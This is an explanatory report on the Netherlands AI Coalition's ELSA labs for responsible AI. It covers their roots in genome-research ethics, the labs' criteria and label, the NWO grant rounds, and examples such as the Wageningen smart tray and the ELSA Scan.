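# ELSA labs: the Dutch AI coalition's model for responsible AI

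## Where the idea of ELSA labs came from

In an ELSA lab, public bodies, companies, research institutions and citizens work together on an AI application in the setting where people will use it. They study its ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) while its design can still change. The lab AI-MAPS in Rotterdam, for example, works on public safety. Some Dutch cities already use algorithms that pick out unusual patterns in video of neighbourhood gatherings, and the partners want to prevent solutions that harm freedom and social wellbeing more than the original problem did. The example comes from the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* (2023), a magazine about the labs and their history.

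The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), a public-private partnership that dates from 2019, developed the lab format and had 23 labs in its portfolio by 2023. ELSA itself originated in genetics and is a generation older.

### From the Human Genome Project to Brussels

Published accounts date ELSA to 1988, to 1989, to "the 1990s" or to 1994. They disagree mostly about which event to count.

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and new head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, told the press that part of the project's budget would go to research on its effects on society. The project was to map and sequence all human DNA. Nobody expected the announcement, according to *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014). *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the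 worry behind it to the history of eugenics and to the fear that carriers of genetic disorders would face stigma and discrimination.

A working group on ethics followed in January 1989 and a first call for research proposals in March. In 1990 the Americans formally established a programme called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social *implications*. It began with 3 per cent of the budget of the institutes' genome centre and reached 5 per cent in 1991, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993.

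Watson's announcement in 1988 was followed by the first working group and call in 1989 and the American programme in 1990. In 1994, the European Union introduced the label ELSA, with an A for *aspects*, in the fourth of the multi-year framework programmes through which it funds research.

*Elsa labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI*, the Netherlands AI Coalition's July 2021 position paper and the basis for the Dutch labs, dates the idea to the 1990s. The paper, edited by Anne Fleur van Veenstra, Liesbet van Zoonen and Natali Helberger, credits the genome researchers themselves, who felt a need to bring society into their work. This gives the researchers a little too much credit. Watson was a director with a budget, and Zwart and colleagues stress that the European label, too, came from funding agencies. Researchers took it up afterwards and made it a recognisable practice.

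Dutch funders took an early interest in ELSA. Dolan and colleagues record that in 2001 the Dutch government put 189 million euros into genomics and earmarked 4 per cent of it for ethical, social, legal and related questions. A Centre for Society and Genomics later housed about fifty ELSA projects. From 2005 the Dutch Research Council (NWO), which later ran the competitions for ELSA lab grants, coordinated the ELSA work of eight national funding agencies.

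Little of this earlier work resembled a lab. *Reflection as a Deliberative and Distributed Practice* describes the usual form as a "flanking project", a study that ran alongside a large scientific programme and was funded from its budget. Van Veenstra, Van Zoonen and Helberger write of the first "ELSA Labs" in the genome project, but they are applying a later term, and they concede that much of the earlier activity consisted of reflections, evaluations or research with end users.

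### Three words for the last letter

The same editors argue that the final letter of the acronym matters because each word it has stood for reflects a different view of technology and society. "Implications" suggests that influence runs one way, from the scientists who produce a technology to the society that lives with the consequences, so people who study implications try to predict them. "Issues" suggests that tension and conflict are normal when a technology and a society meet. "Aspects" is neutral about both the direction of influence and the likelihood of conflict, and the editors remark that it suits the government fund from which the labs were to get their money.

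The A also had a practical use for European researchers. Critics had criticized ELSI as too supportive of genomics, and according to Zwart and colleagues, a new label gave scholars more room to be critical. Ryan and Blok (2023), in *Stop re-inventing the wheel*, find no clear difference in method between ELSI and ELSA. They are probably right about practice, where people used the two terms for much the same work. The distinction between the three words reflects what the Dutch editors wanted ELSA to become more than how people used the terms.

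By the time the Dutch coalition took up the term, European funders had moved on to another one, Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI). *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?* (Forsberg, 2014) quotes a definition by Von Schomberg, who helped introduce the concept. He describes RRI as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other groups in society respond to one another, considering whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. Researchers and funders have to take up these questions when they set the research agenda, because it is too late once there is something to apply.

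Ryan and Blok write that the term RRI was coined in 2010 and first appeared in EU-funded projects around 2011 or 2012, near the end of the Seventh Framework Programme. The next programme, Horizon 2020, made RRI a theme across all its parts, and RRI replaced ELSA as the main label in EU funding. Zwart and colleagues, writing during the change, thought RRI was new mainly in the weight it gave to jobs, competitiveness and other economic returns.

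The coalition picked a name that the European Union had largely dropped. Ryan and Blok say they do not fully understand why the coalition chose it. The long Dutch record in genomics may be part of the reason.

### A university programme and a coalition

In 2016 the association of Dutch universities launched Digital Society (DiSa), a joint research programme on the social questions that digital technology raises. Emile Aarts, a computer scientist and former rector of Tilburg University, later told the Netherlands AI Coalition in an interview that the first idea for ELSA labs came up inside DiSa. Researchers were interested in the programme, but it failed to find funding for long enough to have scientific impact.

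The NL AIC then took up the idea. A task force of employers' federations, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the research organisation TNO and companies such as Philips, IBM and Ahold Delhaize launched the coalition in October 2019. Its founding document, the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Actieagenda Nederlandse AI Coalitie* (2019), is mainly economic. The founders argued that countries that moved first on AI would get most of the gains, and that the Netherlands had to keep up. They named five "building blocks" that every field of application would need: skilled people, research, data sharing, support for young companies, and "societal acceptance and inclusion".

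The plan for that last block already described most features of an ELSA lab, though it did not use the name. The coalition would try out AI in field labs, directly involving the residents, patients, employees or customers concerned. It would draw up ethical, legal and social frameworks with the people affected, test them on real cases and then spread what worked. The stated purpose changed later. Seeking "acceptance" means taking the technology as given and trying to win people over. The coalition afterwards listed "Human Centric AI" among its five blocks, apparently as the new name for this one, and said in its 2023 magazine that it preferred to speak of social awareness and responsibility.

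Human-centric AI is the European and Dutch policy term for AI that respects people's rights and values, but its meaning varies. Ryan and Blok take it to mean that humans keep control over what AI decides. Van Veenstra, Van Zoonen and Helberger object that it usually considers only the individual user or consumer. They wanted the labs to serve public value as well, meaning what a community considers good for it as a whole.

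Aarts took charge of the coalition's Human Centric AI working group at the end of 2019, and the group presented its plan for ELSA labs at about the same time. Behind the plan was a complaint, described in the Netherlands AI Coalition's *All the signs are in place for ELSA Labs and human centred AI* (2021), that developers usually involved citizens only at the very end, when there was little room left for major changes. Aarts had some experience of a different approach from his almost thirty years at Philips Research. In his farewell lecture, *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022), he recalled that Philips Research opened a HomeLab in 2002 to study smart household devices through human-centred design.

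The group based the membership of a lab on the quadruple helix. Innovation researchers had long used "triple helix" for cooperation between government, business and research institutions. The quadruple helix adds society, including both civil society organisations and citizens themselves. In Aarts's version, all four take part as equals, which requires more than consultation.

### The manifesto of 2020

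In November 2020 the working group presented a manifesto to Mona Keijzer, then State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *A call for sensible and responsible AI applications* sets out the argument in English. Algorithms play a growing part in courts, schools, hospitals and public administration. They may carry prejudice or exclude people, and people may lose the ability to oversee decisions they are still responsible for. Almost every government body and company now has a code of ethics, so the group asked how designers could build systems responsibly and how society could use them properly.

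As part of its answer, the group argued that Europe could offer a geopolitical "third way", with people at the centre, between the commercial model of the large technology companies and the model of state control. It thought the Netherlands was well placed to lead because of its strong research and its "polder model", the Dutch habit of settling economic questions by negotiation between organised interests. It also pointed to a Dutch school of ethics that works on the design of technology and examines how and where algorithms are used, and by whom. The group intended ELSA labs to be the means of doing all this. It also praised Dutch work on "Socially Responsible Innovation", the local name for RRI, so it almost certainly knew about that alternative when it chose ELSA.

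Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, contributed to the manifesto. In an interview with the coalition the following spring, he welcomed the strict rules that the European Commission had just proposed for AI, but thought the debate focused too much on what people do not want from the technology and should also address what they do want. He added that the third way was "very relevant economically", and the manifesto makes economic as well as moral arguments.

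The Netherlands AI Coalition explained the philosophical point more fully when it renewed its call in *Mensgerichte Artificiële Intelligentie* (2023). It wanted an ethics "from within", in which those involved work out what a particular system may do to people and society, and then give the values at stake a place in its design and use. People tend to picture ethics instead as a review from outside, like a medical ethics committee that permits or forbids a study. On this point the coalition cited a 2019 handbook by Verbeek and D. Tijink.

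### Growth Fund money and the position paper

The coalition also needed a longer-lasting source of money than DiSa had found. It submitted AiNed, a national AI programme named after a 2018 report on AI in the Netherlands, to the National Growth Fund, which the Dutch government uses to invest in long-term economic growth. The programme started in 2021, and the fund set aside an initial sum of about 10 million euros for ELSA labs. Van Veenstra, Van Zoonen and Helberger attribute this decision to a shared aim. They write that the AiNed bid gave the labs a prominent place, and that the fund gave them even higher priority because it aimed to involve all societal and economic stakeholders from the start of AI development. They were close to the applicant, but the earmarked money supports their account. NWO awarded the first lab grants, which came partly from a separate start-up budget of the ministry.

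In June 2022 Aarts put the Growth Fund's contribution to AI innovation at just over 200 million euros for six years. He calculated that this came to about two euros per inhabitant a year and said it would not make the difference. He also feared that activity would stop when the subsidy ended, which is roughly what had happened to DiSa.

The working group presented the position paper at an online event on 9 July 2021, when the Netherlands AI Coalition was aiming for 25 labs by 2027. The three editors wanted the labs to build on two decades of experience with ELSA. They also disagreed with their funder, the Growth Fund, which had recommended that the labs use two planning models, Societal Readiness Levels and Pathways to Impact. Societal Readiness Levels are numbered levels that rate how far an innovation has come towards fitting into society, modelled on the levels engineers have long used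 to rate the maturity of a technology. A Pathway to Impact is a plan that traces how research will lead to results and how those results will affect the world.

Van Veenstra, Van Zoonen and Helberger called both models "somewhat behind" the state of the art. The ladder rests on the assumption that readiness grows in a straight line, and the pathway on the assumption that the route from research to impact can be mapped in advance. Scholars in fields from sociology to design had come to see technology and society as continually shaping each other. People contest a system, its makers revise it, and the revised system changes what people expect. If residents object to an algorithm, their protest counts on the ladder as a low score that the developers must raise. The editors saw such protest, which can arise long after a system has gone into use, as a reason to redesign the system. They concluded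 that a lab should be a place of continuous joint learning.

The criticism is sound but limited, and advocates of RRI had earlier accused ELSA itself of the same linear thinking. The editors also kept some of that thinking, since the last of their seven requirements for a lab is that it scale up its solutions. Their objection was also easy to miss. Ryan and Blok cite the paper as saying that the labs work with readiness levels and pathways to impact, but the editors had reported that recommendation in order to argue against it.

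The NL AIC has since become the AI Coalition 4 NL (AIC4NL), which calls itself the AI Coalition for the Netherlands in English. It says it builds on the work of the NL AIC since 2019 and of AiNed since 2021. Its current agenda runs from 2025 to 2027, which suggests that the name changed in or around 2025.

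## What counts as an ELSA lab: criteria, label and grants

The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) set out seven requirements for an ELSA lab in May 2021 and repeated them in a position paper that July. It also designed a canvas, a one-page form with seven boxes in which a prospective lab describes its plan. The coalition gave its label to labs that completed the form successfully. NWO, the Dutch research council, awards most of the money in separate competitions. Many labs therefore have a label but no NWO grant, and a few seem to have a grant but no label.

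### The criteria and the canvas

A lab must address an issue that matters to society and aim at "sustainable prosperity in the broadest sense". The position paper suggests the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals as a source of examples. These range from ending poverty to economic growth, so almost any AI project could cite one. The canvas is a little stricter, since it calls for specific and measurable objectives.

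The lab must also collect "validated and documented insights" together with several groups of stakeholders. The criterion does not specify how to validate them, and the labs' plans in the Netherlands AI Coalition's 2023 magazine differ widely. The Defence lab tests whether its findings are workable in realistic case studies. AI-MAPS, the public safety lab, compares its data with existing theories and picks the best explanation. Both methods are respectable, but an insight could pass one test and fail the other.

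A lab must develop its solutions through design thinking, in repeated cycles and "in real-life settings". Designers start from what users need, build a rough version, try it out and revise it. This criterion, more than any other, separates a lab from the older ELSA studies that ran alongside a technical programme. It sets no minimum number of cycles and no standard for how close a trial must be to everyday use. The canvas includes questions about the design method, the cycles and the stakeholders' tasks, but not about the real-life settings.

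The position paper then requires "data heavy and algorithm savvy techniques and methods". Read literally, this means a lab must do technical work, so a purely philosophical study would not qualify. The questions in the corresponding box on the canvas are also mostly technical, although its heading, "Human centered AI approach", suggests a focus on values. They cover where the data come from, which AI methods the lab uses, and how it manages data and keeps its algorithms transparent. Labs chose which questions to answer. AI-MAPS filled the box with rules for storing research data. The Poverty and Debt lab explained why people who have lived in poverty know things that researchers do not. The Northern Netherlands lab, which works on health, listed the four kinds of data it would study.

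The most demanding criterion is that government, business, research institutions and society take equal responsibility for developing and coordinating the lab's activities. The paper provides no way to check this, and equal responsibility could mean equal votes, a share of the budget or a right to stop a project. The canvas omits the word "equal" and covers only which partners take part and how they divide the roles. Náhani Oosterwijk, who coordinated the labs for the coalition, told Computer Weekly that a university must be involved because these are research labs, but this is not one of the seven criteria. She also said that "we constantly strive for" cooperation between all four groups, which makes it sound more like an aim than a condition of entry.

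A lab also needs a policy for communicating its insights and solutions to stakeholders and society, though a newsletter would satisfy this requirement. Under the canvas, a lab should also have a dialogue with society and a learning community that evaluates possible solutions, but neither document requires a lab to publish its failures. The Poverty and Debt lab voluntarily promised to put its documentation online and give reasons for anything it withheld.

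The last criterion makes labs responsible for scaling up their solutions so that they affect society, but it doesn't specify a scale, a date or who should continue the work when a grant ends. The canvas adds a useful question about how the lab will measure its impact. The Defence lab answered that it could count as a success if its solutions were viable and effective and its advisory board accepted them into practice. The Ministry of Defence, the main intended user, sits on that board and therefore helps decide whether the lab has succeeded.

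None of the seven criteria mentions ethics or law. The position paper discusses both at length, and an ELSA lab is unlikely to ignore them, but a plan could technically meet all seven without addressing either. The criteria also don't mention contestability, the idea that people should be able to challenge a system and get a response, even though the coalition called it one of the cornerstones of the criteria. The position paper connects contestability with the requirement to bring the four groups together, whereas the NL AIC's announcement of the paper connects it with the design methods.

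### One canvas filled in: the AI, Media and Democracy Lab

In July 2021, the AI, Media and Democracy Lab in Amsterdam became one of the first six labs to receive the label. The University of Amsterdam runs it with the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, the mathematics and computer science institute CWI, media and civil society partners, and the city. One of its founders, Natali Helberger, co-edited the position paper that contains the criteria. The coalition printed the lab's canvas in the 2023 magazine.

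The lab argues in the box for the societal challenge that a stable democracy depends on sustainable news media. AI can help journalists do research and check facts, and can partly automate news production. Polarisation and disinformation also create a need for tools that detect and moderate content. The lab links this work to the United Nations target on public access to information and fundamental freedoms.

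The lab's listed methods for collecting and validating insights are literature reviews, legal interpretation, expert interviews, surveys, citizen panels and "sandboxing", which means trying out software in a closed-off environment. Short case studies feed into research lines that last several years. The lab hopes to draw general principles from the cases and use these principles to improve later cases.

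The box on design is the most concrete. Each cycle begins with sessions in which participants choose a problem in the media. They then imagine alternative solutions and consider the possible effects of each, using techniques such as scenario analysis and "provocatypes" (prototypes meant to provoke discussion). The aim is a prototype that a later cycle can develop.

Under "Human-centred AI approach", the lab says it will work out how to translate ideas such as transparency, agency and diversity into the design of algorithms and organisations. It will also develop ethical and legal frameworks for using AI responsibly. This is a good answer to the heading, but it leaves out the dataset and AI technique requested in the box.

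In the box on collaboration, the lab lists universities, media companies, regulators, ministries, the city, civil society and citizens. It plans to test tools with their intended users, though "in a lab environment". It does not explain how the partners divide responsibility. It plans to communicate through newsletters, a website, blogs, academic papers and seminars where stakeholders give feedback.

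To scale up, the lab relies partly on the network project, in which the funded labs share what they learn. It hopes that enough media organisations will adopt human-centred systems to shift the balance away from large commercial ones, and that policymakers will use guidelines to push companies in the same direction. It also promises to assess the impact of its solutions as partner companies introduce them, but does not say what measure it will use.

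The plan is thoughtful but skips several of the form's questions. By 2023 the lab had held its label for two years, and the coalition may originally have judged a fuller text. If not, its standard for a completed canvas was lenient.

Six months after the lab received the label, NWO awarded it a €2.1 million grant. According to the University of Amsterdam, the lab's partners at that point included the broadcasters RTL, NPO and BBC, the publisher DPG Media and the Dutch Media Authority.

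### What the label recognises

Any multi-year public-private partnership on AI could receive the NL AIC Label, not just ELSA labs. When the coalition announced the first labels, it said a labelled activity should broaden Dutch knowledge of AI, solve a problem that many organisations share, speed up responsible innovation, strengthen cooperation along the value chain and involve all four groups of the quadruple helix. ELSA labs also had to meet their own criteria. Kees van der Klauw, the coalition's manager, said the label should show whether initiatives fit together, reinforce each other and can learn from each other, "independently of the other content-related requirements imposed on projects".

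The coalition and its members also presented the label as a mark of quality. In its overview of the labs, the Netherlands AI Coalition says that a label recognises an activity's fit with the coalition's goals "and/or the quality of that activity", so it is unclear whether anyone assessed the quality. The coalition evaluated the plans itself and named no outside assessor in its announcements. It also wished the first six labs success in "setting up their consortiums" and finding money. If a lab had yet to assemble its partners, the coalition could not have checked whether they shared responsibility equally. The label recognises a lab's plan and does not certify its results or any AI system it helps to build.

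The coalition seems never to have published an expiry date for the label or a procedure for reviewing or withdrawing it, and no lab appears to have lost it. Of the 22 labs listed in the 2023 magazine, 21 are also among the 25 on the coalition's website. The other appears to have been renamed, since the magazine lists "Contestable Urban AI" where the website lists "Urban Digital Twin". It is unclear whether AIC4NL, which Computable described as a merger of the coalition with AiNed, still awards the label.

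### The grant rounds

A label does not entitle a lab to funding. NWO selects projects by its own criteria, and the coalition said when it announced the first labels that it had no role in allocating the funding. However, NWO and the coalition launched the first call together. The criteria that the 2023 magazine attributes to NWO, such as the make-up of the consortium, the social relevance of the issue and the route to impact, also resemble the coalition's own. Still, only one of the first six labelled labs, the one in Amsterdam, won a grant in NWO's first round.

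AI-MAPS also won a grant in that round and probably got its label afterwards. The NL AIC's announcement of the label refers readers to the network project, which the grant winners were not due to propose until June 2022. The same announcement covered two other labels, for a lab on night-time care for people with severe disabilities and one on sharing data to fight crime.

NWO announced the first grants on 28 January 2022. An independent committee had chosen five projects, which received more than 10.9 million euros in total, or about 2.2 million each (NWO, *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs*, 2022). Five ministries had initiated the call, according to the NL AIC, and the projects were to last five to six years. NWO awarded the grants in four categories. The Defence lab won in defence, AI-MAPS in justice and security, and the Amsterdam lab in culture and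 media. Two labs won in the category for other societal challenges, AI for Sustainable Food Systems in Wageningen and the Northern Netherlands lab in Groningen.

The Ministry of the Interior paid directly for a sixth lab, Poverty and Debt in Heerlen. The 2023 magazine dates the funding of all six to 2021, but that was the year NWO opened its call.

The second call was funded by the National Growth Fund through AiNed. In January 2023 NWO expected to fund four projects with about eight million euros, according to its text in Holland High Tech's *Announcement of NGF Call for Proposals* (2023). Questions from public bodies had shaped the first five labs, but at least half of the new ones had to address questions from companies that develop AI for the market. NWO described the call as the second of three and planned to open it by the end of March 2023.

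The competition took place a year later than planned, with a smaller budget. Computable reported a budget of 6.8 million euros and a 7 May deadline for registering proposals. Proposals had to concern health care, mobility and logistics, the technical industry, or energy and sustainability, and the research had to have a clear economic impact. The final deadline was 1 October 2024, according to *NGF AiNed ELSA Labs*, a notice from ILLC, the University of Amsterdam's logic institute.

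NWO announced the winners on 28 March 2025 (University of Groningen, *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers*, 2025), choosing four labs. The ELSA Lab for Technical Industry, led by University of Groningen researchers, brings together three universities and 13 industrial partners (University of Groningen, *Our challenge is to de-risk the use of AI in Dutch industry*). AI for Health Equity in Amsterdam received 2.3 million euros (I amsterdam, *Amsterdam’s AI for Health Equity Lab secures €2.3m grant*). It studies how to develop medical AI that does not disadvantage people because of race, gender or income. A third lab, at Radboud University in Nijmegen, works on the law and policy of clinical decision support systems, software that helps doctors make decisions. Radboud University's *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare* puts its grant at 1.7 million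 euros.

NWO later funded two more labs. Granted AI's *AiNed Growth Fund Programme*, a page in a grants database, includes only an undated headline from the announcement, about "two additional research projects". One of them is very likely Value Alignment in Medical AI, led by researchers at the university hospital in Utrecht. EWUU (2026), an alliance of four Dutch universities and medical institutions, reported in January that the lab had won a place in NWO's programme with a total budget of 2.3 million euros.

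The third call does not appear to have opened. A Dutch guide to health-care funding, Zorg voor innoveren's *AiNed ELSA Labs call 3*, listed it at 10.2 million euros with no deadline. In June 2024 the Growth Fund's advisers recommended another eight million euros for the labs (Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen*, 2024). They thought the labs had become more important as AI and the questions around it grew more complex. They also noticed that the plans leaned towards legal aspects and asked the applicants to consider the ethical and social ones too. NWO's headline places the two additional labs under the second call, so NWO may have used some of this money for them instead of holding a new competition.

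### How many labs there are

Published totals usually count labels. There were six labelled labs in July 2021. The coalition's website gives a total of 17 in a text that also mentions the January 2022 grants, but then lists 25. The 2023 magazine reports 23 labs but lists 22, the number Oosterwijk also gave Computer Weekly. The numbers on the map in the NL AIC's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (October 2024) run to 25.

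Most of these figures fit together if the coalition kept adding labs without updating its text. The round that included AI-MAPS would have raised the total from 17 to 20, and another round, in which the NL AIC recognised two more labs, would have raised it to 22, but this doesn't explain the magazine's figure of 23.

The coalition first aimed for 25 labs by 2027 and later raised the target to thirty. It had given its label to 25 labs more than two years early, but NWO and the Ministry of the Interior have funded twelve labs, less than half of either target. At least eight of those twelve are on the coalition's list of 25. The Groningen and Nijmegen labs are not, perhaps because the coalition stopped updating the page. Some of the listed labs without these grants may have found money elsewhere, and some may never have got much further than their canvas.

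## The case for ELSA labs and how they are meant to work

Developers who want to build AI responsibly can choose from over 200 sets of ethics guidelines and over 100 ethical frameworks and approaches, according to Van Hilten, Ryan and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects (ELSA) for AI*. The best known in Europe are the seven requirements of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which include human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Few developers would reject any of these principles, but applying them is difficult, and the case for ELSA labs starts from that difficulty.

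### From principles to a lab

The Netherlands AI Coalition's position paper relies here on earlier work in which Van Veenstra, one of its editors, and colleagues compared fifteen well-known ethics frameworks. The frameworks defined their values differently, left it unclear what to do when values conflict, and had no systematic account of who should be responsible for what.

A developer can accept all seven European requirements and still not know what their software should recommend. The Wageningen lab, for example, works on software that advises dairy farmers on treating mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. "Well-being" here could refer to the cow's health, the farmer's income or the public's interest in using fewer antibiotics, and the most profitable treatment may not be the best one for the cow. If the advice is wrong, the farmer, the vet and the software company could all be responsible.

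Legislation settles some of these questions, but van Hilten and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act apply to every sector and so give little specific guidance to any one of them. According to the position paper, legal and technical approaches also share the weakness of human-centric AI, which is that they mostly protect the individual. A system can treat each user well and still harm the community. In a workshop on a weeding robot, participants told van Hilten's team that the robot saves farmers from using pesticides and searching for scarce labour. They also thought that crops might lose genetic diversity if the robot were widely used. Anyone who considered only what each farmer wants would easily miss that risk.

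The editors' answer was public value, but they offered no list of such values. Earlier researchers had identified 72, and the editors concluded that a community has to keep working out which ones matter in a given case and how to weigh them. They accepted that this would raise questions about power and democratic control. They also saw a practical advantage, since officials and citizens tend to find the language of public values more familiar than that of ethics.

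The editors had argued against readiness levels on the grounds that technology and society keep shaping each other. If so, the work of guiding a system has to happen on site, in repeated cycles, with the people who live with it. Guidance during the design phase is not enough, and teaching data scientists some ethics or inviting a philosopher to a session with the developers would not help much either.

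The editors expected these people to disagree, sometimes bitterly. They thought AiNed's plans assumed a society in which groups with different interests compete reasonably and AI is a fairly neutral resource for all. They called this assumption untenable in a polarised country, and mentioned protests against 5G, wind turbines, vaccines and AI itself. A lab should therefore give opponents a way to influence the system.

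The argument shows well that a list of principles is not enough. It is less conclusive as a case for labs in particular, because a company with good user research could also work on site and in cycles. The quadruple helix sets the labs apart, but the editors warned that the citizens who join such projects are usually those with the time and interest, and that a meaningful debate on AI takes basic knowledge that many people lack.

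### Building values into the design

The position paper recommends a family of "by-design" methods. The best known is value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the values at stake while developing a system, ask whose values they are, and look for technical choices that respect them. Privacy by design and non-discrimination by design each apply this approach to a single value. Timing matters a good deal, because a team that considers privacy at the start may decide not to film faces at all, but if it waits until the end, it can only restrict who sees the recordings.

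The Defence lab is trying out a method called team design patterns. A pattern describes the roles, tasks and responsibilities in a team of people and machines, in general terms so that designers can reuse it. For example, a pattern might include recommendations for building a decision-support system that keeps a human in meaningful control. Ivana Akrum and Marlijn Heijnen, two of the lab's researchers, said in the NL AIC's 2024 magazine that they were still investigating whether the patterns help with ethical, legal and societal problems in the military.

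Under contestability by design, a system has built-in ways for several groups to influence it, so that it can accommodate objections its designers did not foresee. With the neighbourhood video algorithms that concern AI-MAPS, for example, residents could find out what counts as unusual, object to it and get the rule changed. This requires transparency, since people cannot challenge a rule they do not know about. The editors complained that organisations often add transparency afterwards to comply with the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), when it should be part of the design.

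### The work process

The coalition's seven criteria require design cycles and real-life settings but do not set out a procedure. In ethicsandtechnology.eu's *Human-centred AI for an inclusive society*, a newcomer to the Defence lab recalled that at the labs' first national congress, every lab seemed to want an "ELSA methodology" but nobody seemed to know what it would look like.

The fullest proposal so far, from Wageningen, is *ELSA Labs for responsible AI* (Wang, Blok and van Hilten, 2025), which divides existing approaches into two groups. Practical methods turn ethical, legal and social aspects into design choices, but risk overlooking power and the structure of an industry. Methods that centre on dialogue bring out such issues, but struggle to change the design. The paper claims that an ELSA lab can both raise these issues and influence the design. Its model combines Responsible Research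 and Innovation with the quadruple helix and with "social labs", in which the groups concerned experiment with solutions together. Participants negotiate over their interests and examine their own assumptions while they work on a concrete system.

Farm data are an example of why one might want both. Van Hilten and colleagues found in the literature that, because suppliers are powerful, farmers consent to terms they may not be aware of. A designer could help by writing a clearer consent form, but farmers would still have to sign it to use the machine. Changing that requires negotiating with the supplier or changing the rules.

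The paper also offers a hands-on work process. In practice, according to the 2024 magazine, the Wageningen lab is a "pop-up lab" that sets up wherever an AI project is under way, such as a technical laboratory or a farm. Participants identify the project's ethical, legal and societal issues, then explore ways to deal with them and experiment with alternative designs. This should give the developer options for a better system. The lab also hopes to learn which issues matter in farming and food and what helps designers act on them, and to collect examples of good practice.

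*Ethics of AI in Practice*, a set of slides by Wang and Blok introducing the lab, lists who may take part. Government includes ministries and municipalities, and industry includes developers, retailers and procurement officers. The academic group consists of researchers and students. Civil society covers consumers and environmental organisations, but also the end user of the application, "farmer, operator, etc". This definition is broad enough that a dairy farmer testing a milking robot for their business could fill the place meant for citizens without representing milk consumers.

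According to the slides, the project pays for two use cases: the advice system for animal health and another for personalised dietary advice. Private companies pay for two "mirror cases": software that reads facial expressions and a sensor platform that measures nitrogen emissions.

In a handbook chapter, *Elsa labs as method to study AI-based systems* (2026), Wang and Blok distinguish three levels the method is meant to address: a micro level, where designers deal with the ethics of a technology; a meso level of power relations within a sector; and a macro level that includes professional identity and the meaning of work. For the mastitis software, one could ask whether the farmer understands the advice, whether the supplier gains power over the farm, and what remains of a farmer's skill when software chooses the treatment. A lab can redesign the software but has much less control over the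 dairy industry, so progress on the larger questions depends on whether companies and policymakers act on what they hear.

Other labs work differently. AI-MAPS starts from a single device, such as a smart lamp post, and asks who makes it, who decided to install it and what problem it should solve. *Navigating many voices* (2025) describes the experimental approach of the Poverty and Debt lab, which the lab calls "ELSA-by-design".

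### An example: the smart tray

Guido Camps, a nutrition researcher at Wageningen, is developing a dining tray that records how people eat. Pressure sensors in the tray weigh the food throughout the meal and a camera films the eater, according to the Hungry Robots Lab, the group where Camps works. Software tracks points on the face to measure chewing and eating speed. Of the two doctoral students working on the tray, Florian Walter does the engineering and Luuk Stellinga, a philosopher, examines the ethics.

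Camps told the NL AIC that the team had identified data privacy and user consent as key concerns, both critical for complying with the GDPR. These findings could affect engineering decisions, such as whether to store the data "locally, in the cloud or not at all".

Cloud storage would make it easy for researchers to compare many eaters, or for a dietitian to follow a patient, but it would also send film of recognisable people to a remote server. Local storage would keep the recordings close to the tray, where fewer people can reach them. If eaters did not consent to any video being stored, the tray itself would have to count bites and chews during the meal and discard the images at once. This would protect eaters the most, but nobody could check the software's counts against the film.

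Camps did not say which option the team had chosen. In Wageningen University & Research's *Measuring what we eat*, the lab says the data belong to the person eating, who could perhaps authorise health professionals to see them. Any of the three designs could respect that principle, but it is easier to guarantee when the data never leave the tray.

The team also found that to earn users' trust, it would have to be open about the monitoring and explain it to them. This may become harder as the research moves into more natural settings. In April 2025, EWUU described a three-course dinner at which Camps and colleagues combined the trays with cameras and with microphones that recorded how much people talked. Camps wanted the meal to be as natural as possible, because laboratory measurements do not always reflect real life. But a microphone at a shared table also picks up a diner's neighbours,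 so one diner's consent is no longer enough.

The tray illustrates well how an ethical finding can reach engineers. It is weaker evidence that this requires an ELSA lab, since any ethics committee would ask about privacy in a study that films people's faces. The collaborators Camps named were ethicists, philosophers and legal scholars. Such cooperation between disciplines is valuable, but it does not yet bring together the four groups of the quadruple helix.

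### The ELSA Scan

The Wageningen researchers have also developed the ELSA Scan, a questionnaire for finding problems early. Van Hilten and colleagues began by searching for articles on the ethical, legal or social effects of AI in agriculture and food. They found 79 and discarded 68, mostly because these were not about farming and food or not about AI. They derived 23 aspects (eight ethical, seven legal and eight social) from the remaining eleven articles and an existing list of general AI principles. Eleven articles is a narrow base, and Mark Ryan, one of the team, wrote two of them alone. The team's summary of the literature relies heavily on one of those two.

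The team then compared the 23 aspects with the requirements of the European expert group and judged that the European questions did not adequately cover nine of them. Animal welfare, for example, had no counterpart. This supports the claim that general frameworks miss things that matter in a particular sector. The team wrote a question for each aspect and tried out a selection in two two-and-a-half-hour workshops. Each workshop used nine questions adapted to the case, plus an opening question that let participants raise their own concerns.

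One workshop covered the weeding robot, which was already on the market. Its six participants came from the company, the Ministry of Agriculture and research, and none came from civil society. The other workshop covered the mastitis software, which was still being designed. The paper's attendance table lists twelve participants, two of them dairy farmers, but its text gives a total of sixteen.

Participants in the robot workshop realised that no formal training certificate existed for operating the machine, which could become a liability problem once many people used it. In the dairy workshop, somebody suggested that the software could also advise farmers when *not* to treat mastitis with antibiotics, and the developer took this up as a possible improvement. The change would be small, but the method is meant to turn discussions of values into changes in what the software does. The participants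 thought they could not have identified some of the issues by answering the questions on their own.

Some questions worked badly, such as one about the trade-off between profit and animal welfare that led to a discussion of liability. Participants in the robot workshop did not know beforehand whether the scan would end in a score, a judgement or recommendations. Researchers in ethics, law and social science at Wageningen then reviewed the questions. The ethicists found some too general to answer in the time available and warned that the scan might not uncover structural issues such as surveillance and data ownership.

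The final version has 25 questions. A developer answers 15 in an online survey, on topics such as the type of AI, data ownership and legal responsibility. An ELSA expert asks the other 10 in an interview, for example how the technology affects local employment and how much control people keep over it. The developer then receives an overview of the issues, with recommendations.

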